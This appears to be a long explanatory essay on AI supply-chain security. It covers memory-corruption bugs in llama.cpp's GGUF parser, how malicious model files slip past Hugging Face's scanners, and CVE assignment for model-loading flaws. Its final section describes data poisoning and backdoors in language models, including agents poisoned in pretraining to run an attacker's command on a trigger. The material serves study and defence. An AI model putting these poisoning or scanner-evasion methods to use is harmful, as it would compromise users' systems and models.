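A file that holds only data can still do harm if the parser, the part of the loader that interprets the file's bytes, mishandles it. The program llama.cpp runs language models stored in the GGUF format. It is written in C and C++, so it has to reserve the right amount of memory for its data. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026) describes an error in how llama.cpp's GGUF parser calculated that amount.

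The error is an integer overflow. A computer stores a whole number in a fixed number of bits, and a result that is too large wraps round to a small one, as a car's mileage counter does after 999,999. If a file declares 2⁶⁰ + 1 items of 16 bytes each, they need 2⁶⁴ + 16 bytes, but the largest number that fits in 64 bits is 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the program calculates 16. It reserves 16 bytes, then copies in far more data than they can hold. In llama.cpp, the parser wrote at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of the reserved memory.

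Those bytes replace whatever the program kept next to the reserved memory. If that includes the address of a function the program will call later, the attacker may be able to redirect the call to other code. This takes far more work than writing a pickle file, because the attacker has to know how the program arranges its memory and get past defences such as randomised memory addresses. The NVD entry describes the out-of-bounds write, not a complete takeover of a computer. *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8 out of 10.

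The same parser has had several such bugs. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) covers an earlier overflow in the same function, and its fix did not cover the places affected by CVE-2026-27940. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes a file whose tensor dimensions make llama.cpp calculate a size of a few megabytes instead of exabytes, and mentions possible code execution. Openwall's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in llama.cpp GGUF Format Parsers* (2026) reported more bugs in May, including a missing upper limit on the number that sets the file's data alignment.

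Some parser bugs involve file paths rather than memory. According to JFrog, MLeap, a library for deploying models, unpacked zipped SavedModel files without checking the file names inside. A malicious archive could overwrite a file outside the intended folder.

Maintainers can fix a parser bug without removing anything legitimate users need. A corrected llama.cpp rejects impossible sizes, which no working model uses. With pickle, however, legitimate models depend on the same feature that attackers use. JFrog argues that a library's maintainers have nothing to fix when a malicious pickle file runs code. The flaws in Keras and Skops fall between these two cases because files in those formats have to name some code, but the loaders failed to enforce their own limits on which code a file could name.

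### A test of Hugging Face's scanners

If the loader's checks fail, a scanner on the site that hosts the model might still catch a malicious file. Digregorio and colleagues compared five such sites, and only Hugging Face documented any scanning. With the company's permission, they uploaded eleven files to test its scanning. Six files opened a command shell using flaws the researchers had found in Keras and Skops. The other five were Keras models included for comparison, and only one of those was malicious. The researchers did not try to disguise the attacks, and they ran the test several weeks after the flaws became public.

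Hugging Face labelled three of the six attacks "Unsafe". A fourth never received a final label because it stayed in one scanner's queue. The remaining two were Skops files, a format that none of the site's scanners supported. Protect AI's scanner returned "No issue", JFrog's returned "not a model", and the site's pickle scanner returned "not a pickle". Hugging Face displays the most severe result, and none of these was a warning, so it labelled both files "Safe".

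The pickle scanner selected files by extension, so it flagged a malicious pickle file with the extension `.pkl` but missed the same file with the extension `.skops`. JFrog's scanner labelled a Keras model "Unsafe" because it had a Lambda layer, although the layer did nothing. Protect AI's scanner flagged the same model as suspicious but reported no issue in a `.keras` file whose Lambda layer opened a shell.

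Eleven files are too few to estimate how often the scanners fail. The scanners' rules also change, and Hugging Face announced in October 2025 that it was adding another service, VirusTotal. But the two "Safe" labels appeared because the site used the same label for files that its scanners had checked and files that they could not read. New detection rules, such as rules for Keras, would not solve that problem.

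### How far practitioners trust the safety options

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with models, without telling them that the study was about security. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the results cover the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Of those, 33 gave machine learning or AI as their main field, and nine gave cybersecurity. Participants saw short programs that loaded a shared model with a safety option off or on, rated their comfort from 1 to 10, and gave reasons for any discomfort.

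| Option | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about code execution, off | Worried about code execution, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

It is reasonable for participants to feel somewhat more comfortable, since both options block real attacks. But four of the eight who still worried about Keras were cybersecurity specialists. Only four of the 44 participants from other fields saw a risk of code execution with `safe_mode` on, although the researchers had found several ways to bypass that setting.

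The larger increase for Keras may come from the word "safe" in the option's name. The survey can't confirm this, because the researchers also told participants that the PyTorch option required separate code for the model's structure, which could have worried them. Thirty-nine of the 53 said that sites with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable. The researchers recruited participants through social media and direct contacts, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. Participants' answers about a piece of code may also differ from what they do at work.

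### How many malicious files are in circulation

Ali and Case built ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs a model while recording its requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a file, start a program or connect to another computer. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026. The tool found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and another 105 in scans that continued until August. A 2026 study by Digregorio and colleagues used a similar method on older files. An earlier project, MalHug, also counted malicious models, by examining the code inside model files.

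| Study | Models or files examined | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and Case, continued scan | 224,164 on Hugging Face, to August 2026 | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Ali and Case, main scan | 105,000 on Hugging Face, from March to May 2026 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Digregorio and colleagues, 2026 | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files, from repositories last updated in 2025 | 23 | 1 in 3,400 |
| MalHug, 2024 | More than 705,000 on Hugging Face | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |

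These rates don't establish a trend, because the studies covered different formats and used different methods. Most of the counts are probably too low. Ali and Case also ran the existing scanners on a sample of 10,000 models and checked by hand all 565 that the scanners flagged. Eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them. In their large scan, Digregorio and colleagues monitored only loading, which would miss models that act later, when someone uses them. In Ali and Case's main scan, 19 of the 41 malicious models acted later. Digregorio and colleagues also left out 10,815 files that needed additional software to run.

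Among existing scanners, ModelScan detected 29% of those 41 models, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. The comparison favours ModelShield because it includes only models that ModelShield had already found. In the sample of 10,000, 557 of the 565 models that the scanners flagged were harmless.

A malicious file is not always a serious attack. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was presented as a language model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but its file was only 10.2 kilobytes. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the victim's computer. The file was downloaded 108 times in the three days before ModelShield flagged it, though automated tools may have made some of those downloads.

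Many other files labeled "malicious" are harmless demonstrations. Digregorio and colleagues examined the malicious models that Kellas and colleagues had collected and reclassified 21 as benign, because their own definition requires an attempt to compromise the computer. Eighteen of those did little more than print a message. The traced pickle file that prints "hello" would likewise be benign under Digregorio's definition, though malicious under Kellas's.

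Warnings about model files far outnumber confirmed attacks. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These issues include features that honest developers also use, such as Lambda layers, so the total is a poor measure of how many attackers have uploaded files.

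## Which model-loading flaws receive a CVE identifier

An ordinary malicious pickle file can give an attacker control of the clinic's server if the clinic loads it with PyTorch's restrictions turned off. A model file that bypasses those restrictions while they are on can do the same damage, but only the bypass is likely to lead to a CVE identifier, because PyTorch's developers had told users that the restricted loader was safe.

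A security boundary is a separation that a product's maker promises to enforce, such as the one between the data in a model file and the commands a computer runs. Crossing it violates an explicit security policy, and such a violation is part of the CVE definition of a vulnerability. Whether a loading flaw gets an identifier usually depends on whether somebody promised such a boundary and whose product failed to enforce it, though there are exceptions, some of them hard to justify.

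### PyTorch's restricted loader

CVE-2025-32434 identifies a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a crafted model file run an attacker's commands even when the user had set `weights_only` to true. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, explained that it was a vulnerability because PyTorch's documentation treated the setting as safe, and people used it because they knew the alternative was dangerous. Zhou's report appears in OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists GitHub as the CNA and gives a severity score of 9.3. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

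PyTorch's developers would not count the same attack as a vulnerability if `weights_only` were off. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in the version released with 2.6.0, describes models as programs and lists running untrusted models among the dangers that the developers don't consider vulnerabilities. It says that users must never load an untrusted file with the setting off, and that loading with the setting on is "secure to our knowledge". PyTorch's *Reporting Security Issues*, released with the much older version 1.13.1, had a few lines on where to send reports and didn't mention untrusted models.

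In October 2025, PyTorch's developers narrowed their promise by adding the warnings about denial of service and memory corruption to the documentation. Three months later, a memory corruption flaw in that loader still received a CVE identifier. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* describes a crafted file that could corrupt memory with `weights_only` on, and potentially run code. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8, and PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes it.

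The identifier is consistent with the new warning. The developers had written that they try to prevent memory corruption. They admitted that this defence may have bugs, but they didn't rule those bugs out as vulnerabilities.

### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Digregorio and colleagues found three flaws in Keras and three in Skops, and all six received CVE identifiers. In each case, the developers had presented the flawed feature as a security measure.

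| Product | What went wrong | Identifier | Severity | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | The loader accepted ordinary Python functions as layers | CVE-2025-1550 | 7.3 | Version 3.9 accepts only a short list of trusted modules |
| Keras | A model could misuse Keras's own internal functions, including one that turns safe mode off | CVE-2025-8747, CVE-2025-9906 | 8.6 each | Stricter checks on imported objects, and a ban on several internal functions |
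| Keras | The loader ignored safe mode for files in an older format | CVE-2025-9905 | 7.3 | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to that format |
| Skops | The check covered only part of the name of what the loader would use | CVE-2025-54413 | 8.7 | Version 0.12.0 checks the whole name and shows it to the user |
| Skops | The loader ignored part of the name that the user had approved | CVE-2025-54412 | 8.7 | Version 0.12.0 requires that part to be correct |
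| Skops | A tool for documenting models silently switched to an unsafe loader | CVE-2025-54886 | 8.4 | Version 0.13.0 does this only with the user's permission |

Google assigned the four Keras identifiers, and GitHub assigned the three for Skops. The second Keras flaw received two identifiers, one for a way to download files and one for turning safe mode off. A JFrog researcher independently reported the download method at about the same time. The second flaw also bypassed the fix for the first. When a fix is incomplete, the CVE rules let a CNA choose between assigning a new identifier and using the existing one.

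Before this work, no CVE identifier covered the `.keras` format or safe mode. In February 2024, however, somebody had reported on Huntr, a site that pays for reports of flaws, that it was dangerous for Keras's loader to use pickle when reading weights from one rarely used type of file. Huntr appears to have rejected the report. Keras's developers stopped the loader from using pickle for those files in January 2025 but published no advisory, so users who relied on CVE identifiers had no sign that they needed the new version.

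### Google's refusal and Keras's repair

The Keras flaw involving HDF5, an older format for saving whole models, led to a disagreement about what safe mode was for. If a user loaded an HDF5 file with `safe_mode=True`, Keras ignored the setting without a warning, and code in a Lambda layer could still run.

Digregorio and colleagues reported this to Google's Open Source Security Team, which coordinates reports for projects connected with Google. The team marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and later explained that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" because it didn't consider the option reliable enough. It had changed its view while handling the previous report, in which the researchers had turned safe mode off through Keras's own functions. The team advised against relying on safe mode for that level of protection and conceded that the name might be poorly chosen.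 It also stressed that it didn't speak for the Keras developers, who might disagree, and suggested contacting them on GitHub.

The researchers did so through a private advisory. Keras's developers acknowledged the problem and extended safe mode to HDF5 files, including the restrictions they had added after the earlier reports. Google, as the CNA, assigned the flaw CVE-2025-9905. This followed the CVE rules despite the security team's refusal, because a CNA should accept a maker's decision that its product has a vulnerability, and the Keras developers were the makers.

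Google's team told the researchers that a truly safe mode for this purpose isn't really possible in Python. That is reasonable as a general argument, and the second Keras flaw, which bypassed the fix for the first, supports it. But the argument doesn't apply to the HDF5 flaw, because Keras had no check there to bypass, and the developers' fix showed that adding one was feasible.

A better reason to refuse was that the limitation was documented. According to the documentation, `safe_mode` applied only to the newer Keras format, so a careful reader could have known that HDF5 files got no protection. However, a user who explicitly turns on safe mode and sees no error has good reason to believe that it is working. Keras could easily have rejected the combination of safe mode and an HDF5 file, or displayed a warning.

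Flaws in Keras's safe mode have continued to receive CVE identifiers. OSV's *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026) describes CVE-2026-1462, which affects Keras 3.13.0. Even with safe mode on, a `.keras` file could make Keras load a separate TensorFlow model chosen by the attacker, and that model could run code during inference. The entry refers to the "security guarantees" of safe mode, although Google's team had advised people months earlier not to rely on safe mode.

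### Documented dangers and disputed records

A CVE identifier is more likely to be disputed when the software's maker has already warned users about the danger. Three libraries that many machine-learning programs use have CVE records tagged "disputed".

| Product and identifier | Who disputes it | Reason | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy, CVE-2019-6446 | Third parties | Loading pickled objects from trusted sources may be legitimate | 9.8 |
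| scikit-learn, CVE-2020-13092 | Third parties | The documentation describes the function as unsafe, and users are responsible for using it securely | 9.8 |
| joblib, CVE-2024-34997 | The supplier | The affected code handles only trusted content that the program has cached | 7.5 |

NumPy is the standard Python library for working with tables of numbers, and its `numpy.load` function could run code from a pickled file. The CVE Program's *CVE-2019-6446* (2019) originally covered versions up to 1.16.0 and now covers every version before 1.16.3. NumPy's developers changed the function in 1.16.3 to refuse pickled objects unless the user allows them. The record also links to security notices from Fedora, openSUSE and Red Hat, so these Linux distributors considered the problem worth an update.

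The case for disputing the NumPy record would be weaker under the current rule on changed defaults, but that rule isn't retroactive, and the record is still tagged as disputed.

Even if the documented behaviour of `joblib.load()` were a vulnerability, scikit-learn would be an odd product to blame for it. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2020-13092* (2020), scikit-learn can run commands from an untrusted file passed to that function, but the function belongs to joblib, a separate library for saving Python objects.

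In the CVE Program's *CVE-2024-34997* (2024), the maintainers of the Joblib library object that the affected code reads only trusted content from a cache, where a program keeps results for later use. If so, an outside attacker cannot supply a malicious file. This argument does not depend on whether users saw a warning. CISA nevertheless added a severity score of 7.5 and recorded that a demonstration of the attack existed.

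Two Linux distributors drew opposite conclusions from that record. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-34997* (2024) lists joblib as "not affected" in every supported release it covers, while Debian's *CVE-2024-34997* lists it as vulnerable, even in the newer version 1.5.3. An administrator who runs both systems could get an alert on Debian but not on Ubuntu.

A high CVSS severity score doesn't settle such disputes, because the score is an estimate of how much damage an attack could do, assuming the vulnerability exists. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-6446* (2019) and *CVE-2020-13092* (2020) both show a score of 9.8, which counts as critical. A scanner that displays the score but omits the "disputed" tag would rank scikit-learn's documented loading function among the most urgent problems on a computer.

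TensorFlow's developers go further than PyTorch's in excluding malicious models. In their security policy, they equate using an untrusted model with running untrusted code and recommend a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. They treat memory corruption in a TensorFlow operation as a security issue only if an attacker can exploit it through "production-grade, benign models", for example by sending a harmful input to a legitimate X-ray classifier.

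The memory errors in llama.cpp's GGUF parser received CVE identifiers even though exploiting them required a malicious model file. A very similar bug in TensorFlow could fall outside its developers' policy on what counts as a vulnerability. A GGUF parser should only read data, but TensorFlow's developers regard a model as a program that can already do harm. Someone who finds such a bug could still challenge that policy, because under the CVE rules a developer's denial isn't final.

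One recent PyTorch report is a borderline case. In March 2026, ez-lbz (2026), in *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize*, objected that PyTorch's loader for `.pt2` files gives users no option to require safe loading. The file's settings, or an error during loading, can make the loader fall back to unrestricted pickle. PyTorch's general warning about untrusted models covers this danger. But a user who knows that `torch.load` now restricts pickle by default could reasonably be surprised, and CNAs should treat surprising, poorly documented defaults as vulnerabilities. A similar silent fallback in the Skops documentation tool received CVE-2025-54886.

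### Products that call an unsafe loader

A documented danger in one product can become a vulnerability in another. Transformers4Rec, part of NVIDIA's Merlin software, is a library for building systems that recommend products or articles. One of its functions restored saved training sessions by calling `torch.load` without any safety setting. Girnus (2025) showed in *CVE-2025-23298* that loading a malicious file this way could run commands with the highest privileges on the computer.

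Girnus works for the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research programme at the security company Trend Micro. The programme reported the flaw on 22 May 2025, and the advisory appeared on 13 August. NVIDIA replaced the call with its own loading function, which accepts only approved classes.

Girnus describes pickle's ability to run code as a feature rather than a bug, but NVIDIA's library can still receive an identifier for using it unsafely. Under the CVE rules, if another product's function can be used securely, each product known to use it insecurely gets its own identifier. PyTorch offered a safer way to load the file, and NVIDIA's programmers hadn't used it. NVIDIA could also fix its library without any change to PyTorch or Python.

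Rapid7 describes a similar flaw, CVE-2026-31229, in versions up to 1.20.1 of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library for testing how well models withstand attacks. The affected part works with Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs, and calls `torch.load` without requiring the restricted mode. An attacker could put a malicious model in the storage that the job reads from, or change the setting that selects the model. The attacker could then run commands on the computer that tests the model, which permission to add a file to shared storage shouldn't allow.

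Flair's developers explicitly turned off PyTorch's `weights_only` restriction. The *AI Security Advisory* from HiddenLayer, a company that researches the security of AI systems, lists the resulting flaw as CVE-2026-3071, published in February 2026. HiddenLayer also lists CVE-2025-49655, a similar flaw in Keras, where a component that wraps PyTorch layers called PyTorch's loader with `weights_only` set to false.

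Updating to PyTorch 2.6 or later, where the restricted loader is the default, should block the simplest attacks on NVIDIA's library and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, even without changes to their own code. It wouldn't help with Flair, whose code overrides the default. Because exposure depends partly on the PyTorch version, a scanner that checks only the Toolbox's version can't determine how exposed a particular computer is.

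Some model-loading flaws violate a security boundary that exists whether or not the vendor promises that model files are safe to load. HiddenLayer describes one such flaw, CVE-2026-45833, in ChromaDB, a database often used with language models. A user with permission to update a collection of documents could make the server load a malicious Hugging Face model with `trust_remote_code` turned on. That setting is supposed to record the consent of the person whose computer will run the code, but here an attacker could give consent in place of the server's owner. Permission to edit a collection clearly shouldn't include control of the whole server, even if the documentation doesn't say so.

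HiddenLayer's list also includes CVE identifiers for some model-loading flaws but not for other, similar ones. MLflow, a tool for managing models, received CVE-2024-37053 because loading a scikit-learn model from its server could run a malicious pickle file. In September 2026, MLflow received CVE-2026-79721 for importing whatever code a model's settings file named. HiddenLayer gives only its own advisory numbers for two comparable flaws, one in PyTorch Lightning's tool for combining saved files and the other in TensorFlow Probability's handling of a layer that contains pickled code.

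The mechanism doesn't explain why MLflow has identifiers and the other two products don't. The products' makers may have had different policies, or perhaps nobody pursued a request. Most of the relevant CVE rules are recommendations, so CNAs can also decide similar cases differently. The lack of an identifier is therefore weak evidence that a product loads models safely.

### Scanners that miss a malicious file

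Picklescan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, looks for dangerous functions in pickle files. Before version 0.0.25, its list of dangerous functions omitted Python's `ssl` module, which handles encrypted connections. A malicious file could use that module to send information to an attacker without triggering a warning. This omission received CVE-2025-46417.

The identifier is hard to reconcile with the clause on imperfect detection (4.1.6). Any installed library may contain a function that an attacker can misuse, so a list of forbidden functions will always be incomplete, just as a virus scanner's list is. The older wording, in force in 2025, made an exception for products that fail to detect a specific pattern they claim to detect, but a general claim to find dangerous pickle files doesn't obviously qualify.

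There are two arguments for the identifier. The first is that the omission was a specific mistake with a specific repair, and operators of scanning services learned from the identifier that they should install the repair. But the same is true of almost every virus that a scanner misses. The second is that a list of forbidden functions is "fundamentally ineffective" against pickle, and such ineffectiveness is one of the exceptions in the clause. If that is right, the whole method has a single vulnerability, and a separate identifier for each function missing from the list makes little sense.

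Other picklescan flaws fit the rules better. The Hacker News' *PyTorch* reported three critical ones in December 2025. In one of them, CVE-2025-10156, an incorrect checksum in a zip archive stopped picklescan from examining the archive, although PyTorch could still load the model inside. Even a complete list of dangerous functions would not have helped, because the flaw was a specific mistake in how the scanner read files, which its maintainers could correct.

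Such mistakes are possible whenever a scanner and a loader interpret the same file differently. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) looks for these differences by fuzzing, or giving programs many unusual inputs and comparing what they do. If a scanner stops at an instruction that Python accepts, an attacker can put malicious instructions after it. Researchers can test for that kind of error, but nobody can list every function that might be dangerous.

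A scanner can also run the malicious code it is supposed to detect. HiddenLayer reported in December 2024 that Watchtower, a scanner from Bosch's AIShield, executed malicious code inside Keras models when it loaded them. This is worse than failing to detect the code, because scanning a suspicious file would trigger the attack the user was trying to avoid. That is a stronger reason to assign a CVE identifier than a name missing from picklescan's list, but HiddenLayer lists the two Watchtower flaws only under its own advisory numbers.

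### The malicious file itself

The clinic's malicious classifier wouldn't normally get a CVE identifier, however much damage it did, because the CVE rules distinguish general-purpose malicious code from vulnerabilities. Research on model scanners makes the same distinction. *DITTO* (2026), a study of a scanner for pickle models, assumes that the loading library is trustworthy but that the downloaded file may not be. Under those assumptions, an attack can succeed without any flaw in the library.

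An identifier for the file would also be of little use. It would need to specify a product and its affected versions, but an attacker can upload the same code under another name within minutes. The site can instead remove the file, and security vendors can update their programs to detect it, as they do with other malware.

A tampered copy of a legitimate model is closer to the XZ Utils case. If an intruder added code to one version of a classifier used by thousands of hospitals, a CNA could assign an identifier so that the hospitals would know which version to replace.

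A flaw in the software that loaded the file can receive its own CVE identifier, regardless of what is done about the file. The maker of the clinic's image viewer has something to repair if the viewer turned off PyTorch's restrictions without notice, but probably doesn't if the clinic's technician turned them off after reading the warning.

### Whether users can tell a warning from a flaw

This system arguably expects too much of users. A doctor or data scientist who loads a classifier sees the same result whether the code ran because of a bug or because of behaviour described deep in a manual. CERT/CC made a similar point in a notice about Lambda layers in older versions of Keras, saying that users may assume a trained model runs only the code needed to make a prediction and won't, for example, contact a network. It recommended that developers bring their stated policies and their software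 into line with these assumptions as far as possible.

The CVE definition supports this objection because it includes implicit security policies. The history of that Keras problem, which received CVE-2024-3660, also supports it. The problem was that versions before 2.13 ran code from a model file by default, with no safe mode to prevent it. Since safe mode didn't exist yet, Keras's developers had not broken a promise about it.

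The survey by Digregorio and colleagues suggests that people often miss warnings. PyTorch's policy forbids loading untrusted files with the restriction off, but nearly half of the participants didn't worry about code execution when a program loaded a shared PyTorch model that way.

Still, giving every documented danger an identifier would not help these users much. Python's pickle module would need one, and scanners would then flag almost every computer with Python installed. Administrators would have no safe version to install, since programs that save ordinary Python objects depend on the dangerous behaviour. After enough such alerts, administrators would start to ignore them.

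The objection is much stronger when a maker could choose a safer default, as NumPy's developers did in 2019 and PyTorch's did in version 2.6. Both changes benefit users who have never read the documentation. The CVE rules also allow CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities as attitudes change, and give the example of products that send data over a network without encryption, which people once accepted as normal. Loading a downloaded model with unrestricted pickle by default could also come to be recognised as a vulnerability, particularly now that PyTorch has shown that a popular library can use a safer default.

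Basing CVE identifiers on developers' promises also gives developers a reason to promise less. Keras's developers tried to make untrusted models safer to load, and each failure of safe mode could receive another CVE identifier. TensorFlow's developers say that loading an untrusted SavedModel is like running untrusted code, so a SavedModel that does harm breaks no promise. Someone who compared the two formats by counting CVE identifiers could easily choose the one whose developers offer less protection.

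## Attacks that change a model through its data

The clinic's second classifier came in a harmless file and ran on sound software, but its training data included altered images. In data poisoning, the attacker puts bad examples in the training data, and the developer's own training program fits the model's weights to them along with the good ones.

Data poisoning succeeds only if the attacker's examples reach the training data, the model learns the pattern in them, and the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. Ordinary tests may catch poisoning that lowers a model's accuracy, but they usually miss a backdoor.

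### Getting examples into the training data

Developers train large models on billions of pictures or web pages, too many to check by hand. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an outsider could exploit this. Many image datasets are only lists of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domain names expire, and whoever buys one can serve any picture under the old caption. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60 a year.

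Attackers could also alter training data through Wikipedia. AI developers train on copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes on a predictable schedule. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before Wikipedia copies the page stays in that copy even after they undo it.

To test whether such small shares of the data matter, Carlini and colleagues altered 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the data) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had used expired domains to attack two of the datasets, and found none. A simple defence is to publish a checksum for every picture. A swapped picture then fails the check, but so does one that its owner has only resized.

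Text for language models passes through more filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted on a random web page would end up in a training set. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the final data. The researchers simulated the attack on saved pages and posted nothing. Online adverts would not work for an attacker, because their content never appears in the extracted text.

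### One optimisation inside another

Let *D* be the honest training data and *P* the attacker's examples. Write *f*(*x*; *θ*) for the model's output on input *x* when its weights are *θ*, and *L* for the loss, which measures how far an output is from its label *y*. Training solves the inner problem:

*θ*(*P*) = the weights *θ* that minimise the sum of *L*(*f*(*x*; *θ*), *y*) over all examples (*x*, *y*) in *D* and *P*

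The attacker faces the outer problem. If *T*(*x*) is the input *x* with the trigger added, and *t* is the output the attacker wants, the task is to

choose *P* to maximise the share of inputs *x* for which *f*(*T*(*x*); *θ*(*P*)) = *t*

That share is the attack's success rate. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) requires the attacker to keep the poisoned model's accuracy on clean inputs above the level the user will accept, since the user would reject a worse model. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits the size of *P* to a set fraction of *D*.

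The attacker controls the weights only indirectly, through *P*. Solving the outer problem exactly would require training a new model for every candidate *P*, and neither group of researchers tried. Both used a crude method that works well enough, choosing a trigger, adding it to randomly selected examples and changing their labels.

### Ten mislabelled X-rays

The simplified classifier from the clinic shows how training produces a backdoor. Its score is 5*a* + *wc* − 3, where *a* is the lung's cloudiness, *c* is the corner's brightness and *w* is the weight on *c*. A score above 0 means "pneumonia". Suppose training minimises the sum of the squared differences between the scores and their targets, which are 1 for images labelled "pneumonia" and −2 for images labelled "healthy". The developer has 1,000 untampered images, and an attacker adds ten.

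| Images | Number | *a* | *c* | Label | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, black corner | 498 | 0.8 | 0 | Pneumonia | 1 |
| Sick, corner white by chance | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | Pneumonia | 1 |
| Healthy, black corner | 500 | 0.2 | 0 | Healthy | −2 |
| Poisoned: sick, white square added | 10 | 0.8 | 1 | Healthy | −2 |

Without the poisoned images, the weights 5 and −3 with *w* = 0 fit every image exactly. After the poisoned images are added, 5 and −3 still fit all the black-corner images, so training can leave those two numbers unchanged. The model receives the same input for all twelve white-corner images, so it must give them the same score. The score with the smallest squared error is the average of their targets, (2 × 1 + 10 × −2) / 12 = −1.5. Solving 5 × 0.8 + *w* − 3 = −1.5 gives *w* = −2.5.

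That is a weaker backdoor than the *w* = −6 used earlier, but any sick patient with *a* = 0.8 whose image has a white square in the corner now scores −1.5, and the software reports "healthy". Of the 1,000 clean images, the model gets only the two with naturally white corners wrong. Its accuracy on them falls from 100% to 99.8%, a drop few developers would investigate.

Adding a million more ordinary images with black corners would leave *w* at −2.5, because *c* is 0 in all of them and *w* has no effect on their scores. Only clean, white-cornered images of sick patients counteract the attack. Twenty of those instead of two would bring the score to exactly 0, the borderline. An attacker therefore does best with a trigger that almost never appears in clean data.

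### Why a safe file format does not help

The poisoned classifier's file differs from the clean one only in the stored number *w*, which is −2.5 instead of 0. The safetensors format can store either value. A loader can check that a file has the right number of values in the right places, but every value of *w* is valid, and the file contains no instructions for a malware scanner to find.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likewise distinguishes a model's learned behaviour from malicious code in its file, which malware scanners can look for. A safe file format protects the clinic's computer when it loads the model, but the model may still have learned to give wrong diagnoses.

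### From stop signs to 250 documents

Gu and colleagues studied a malicious firm hired to train a model, which has more power than the attacker who added ten X-rays. In one test, they added copies of handwritten digits to the training data with a few bright pixels in the corner, each labelled one digit too high. The model misread more than 99% of test digits with those pixels as intended, while its error on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a model trained without the altered copies. They also trained a detector of American road signs to classify a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. This worked on 90.3% of stop signs and lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

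*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of samples an attacker must plant stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers had long measured such attacks by the percentage of the data that an attacker had to control, which the study showed to be the wrong measure. It had made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of the text used to train one is an enormous amount to plant.

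Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, as is normal, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed into each training set 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

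The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The clinic example shows the same pattern, though it is too simple to prove anything about language models.

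Gibberish is easy to teach, and the study did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor for a harder behaviour would survive later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the web text used for pretraining, the long first stage, and then trained the models on clean data in three further stages to make agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's program.

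The backdoor survived. When the trigger occurred naturally in the user's own request, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was an unusual string planted in material that the agent reads, the attack worked on only 10.5% of requests with the largest model. Without a trigger, the command almost never appeared, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability.

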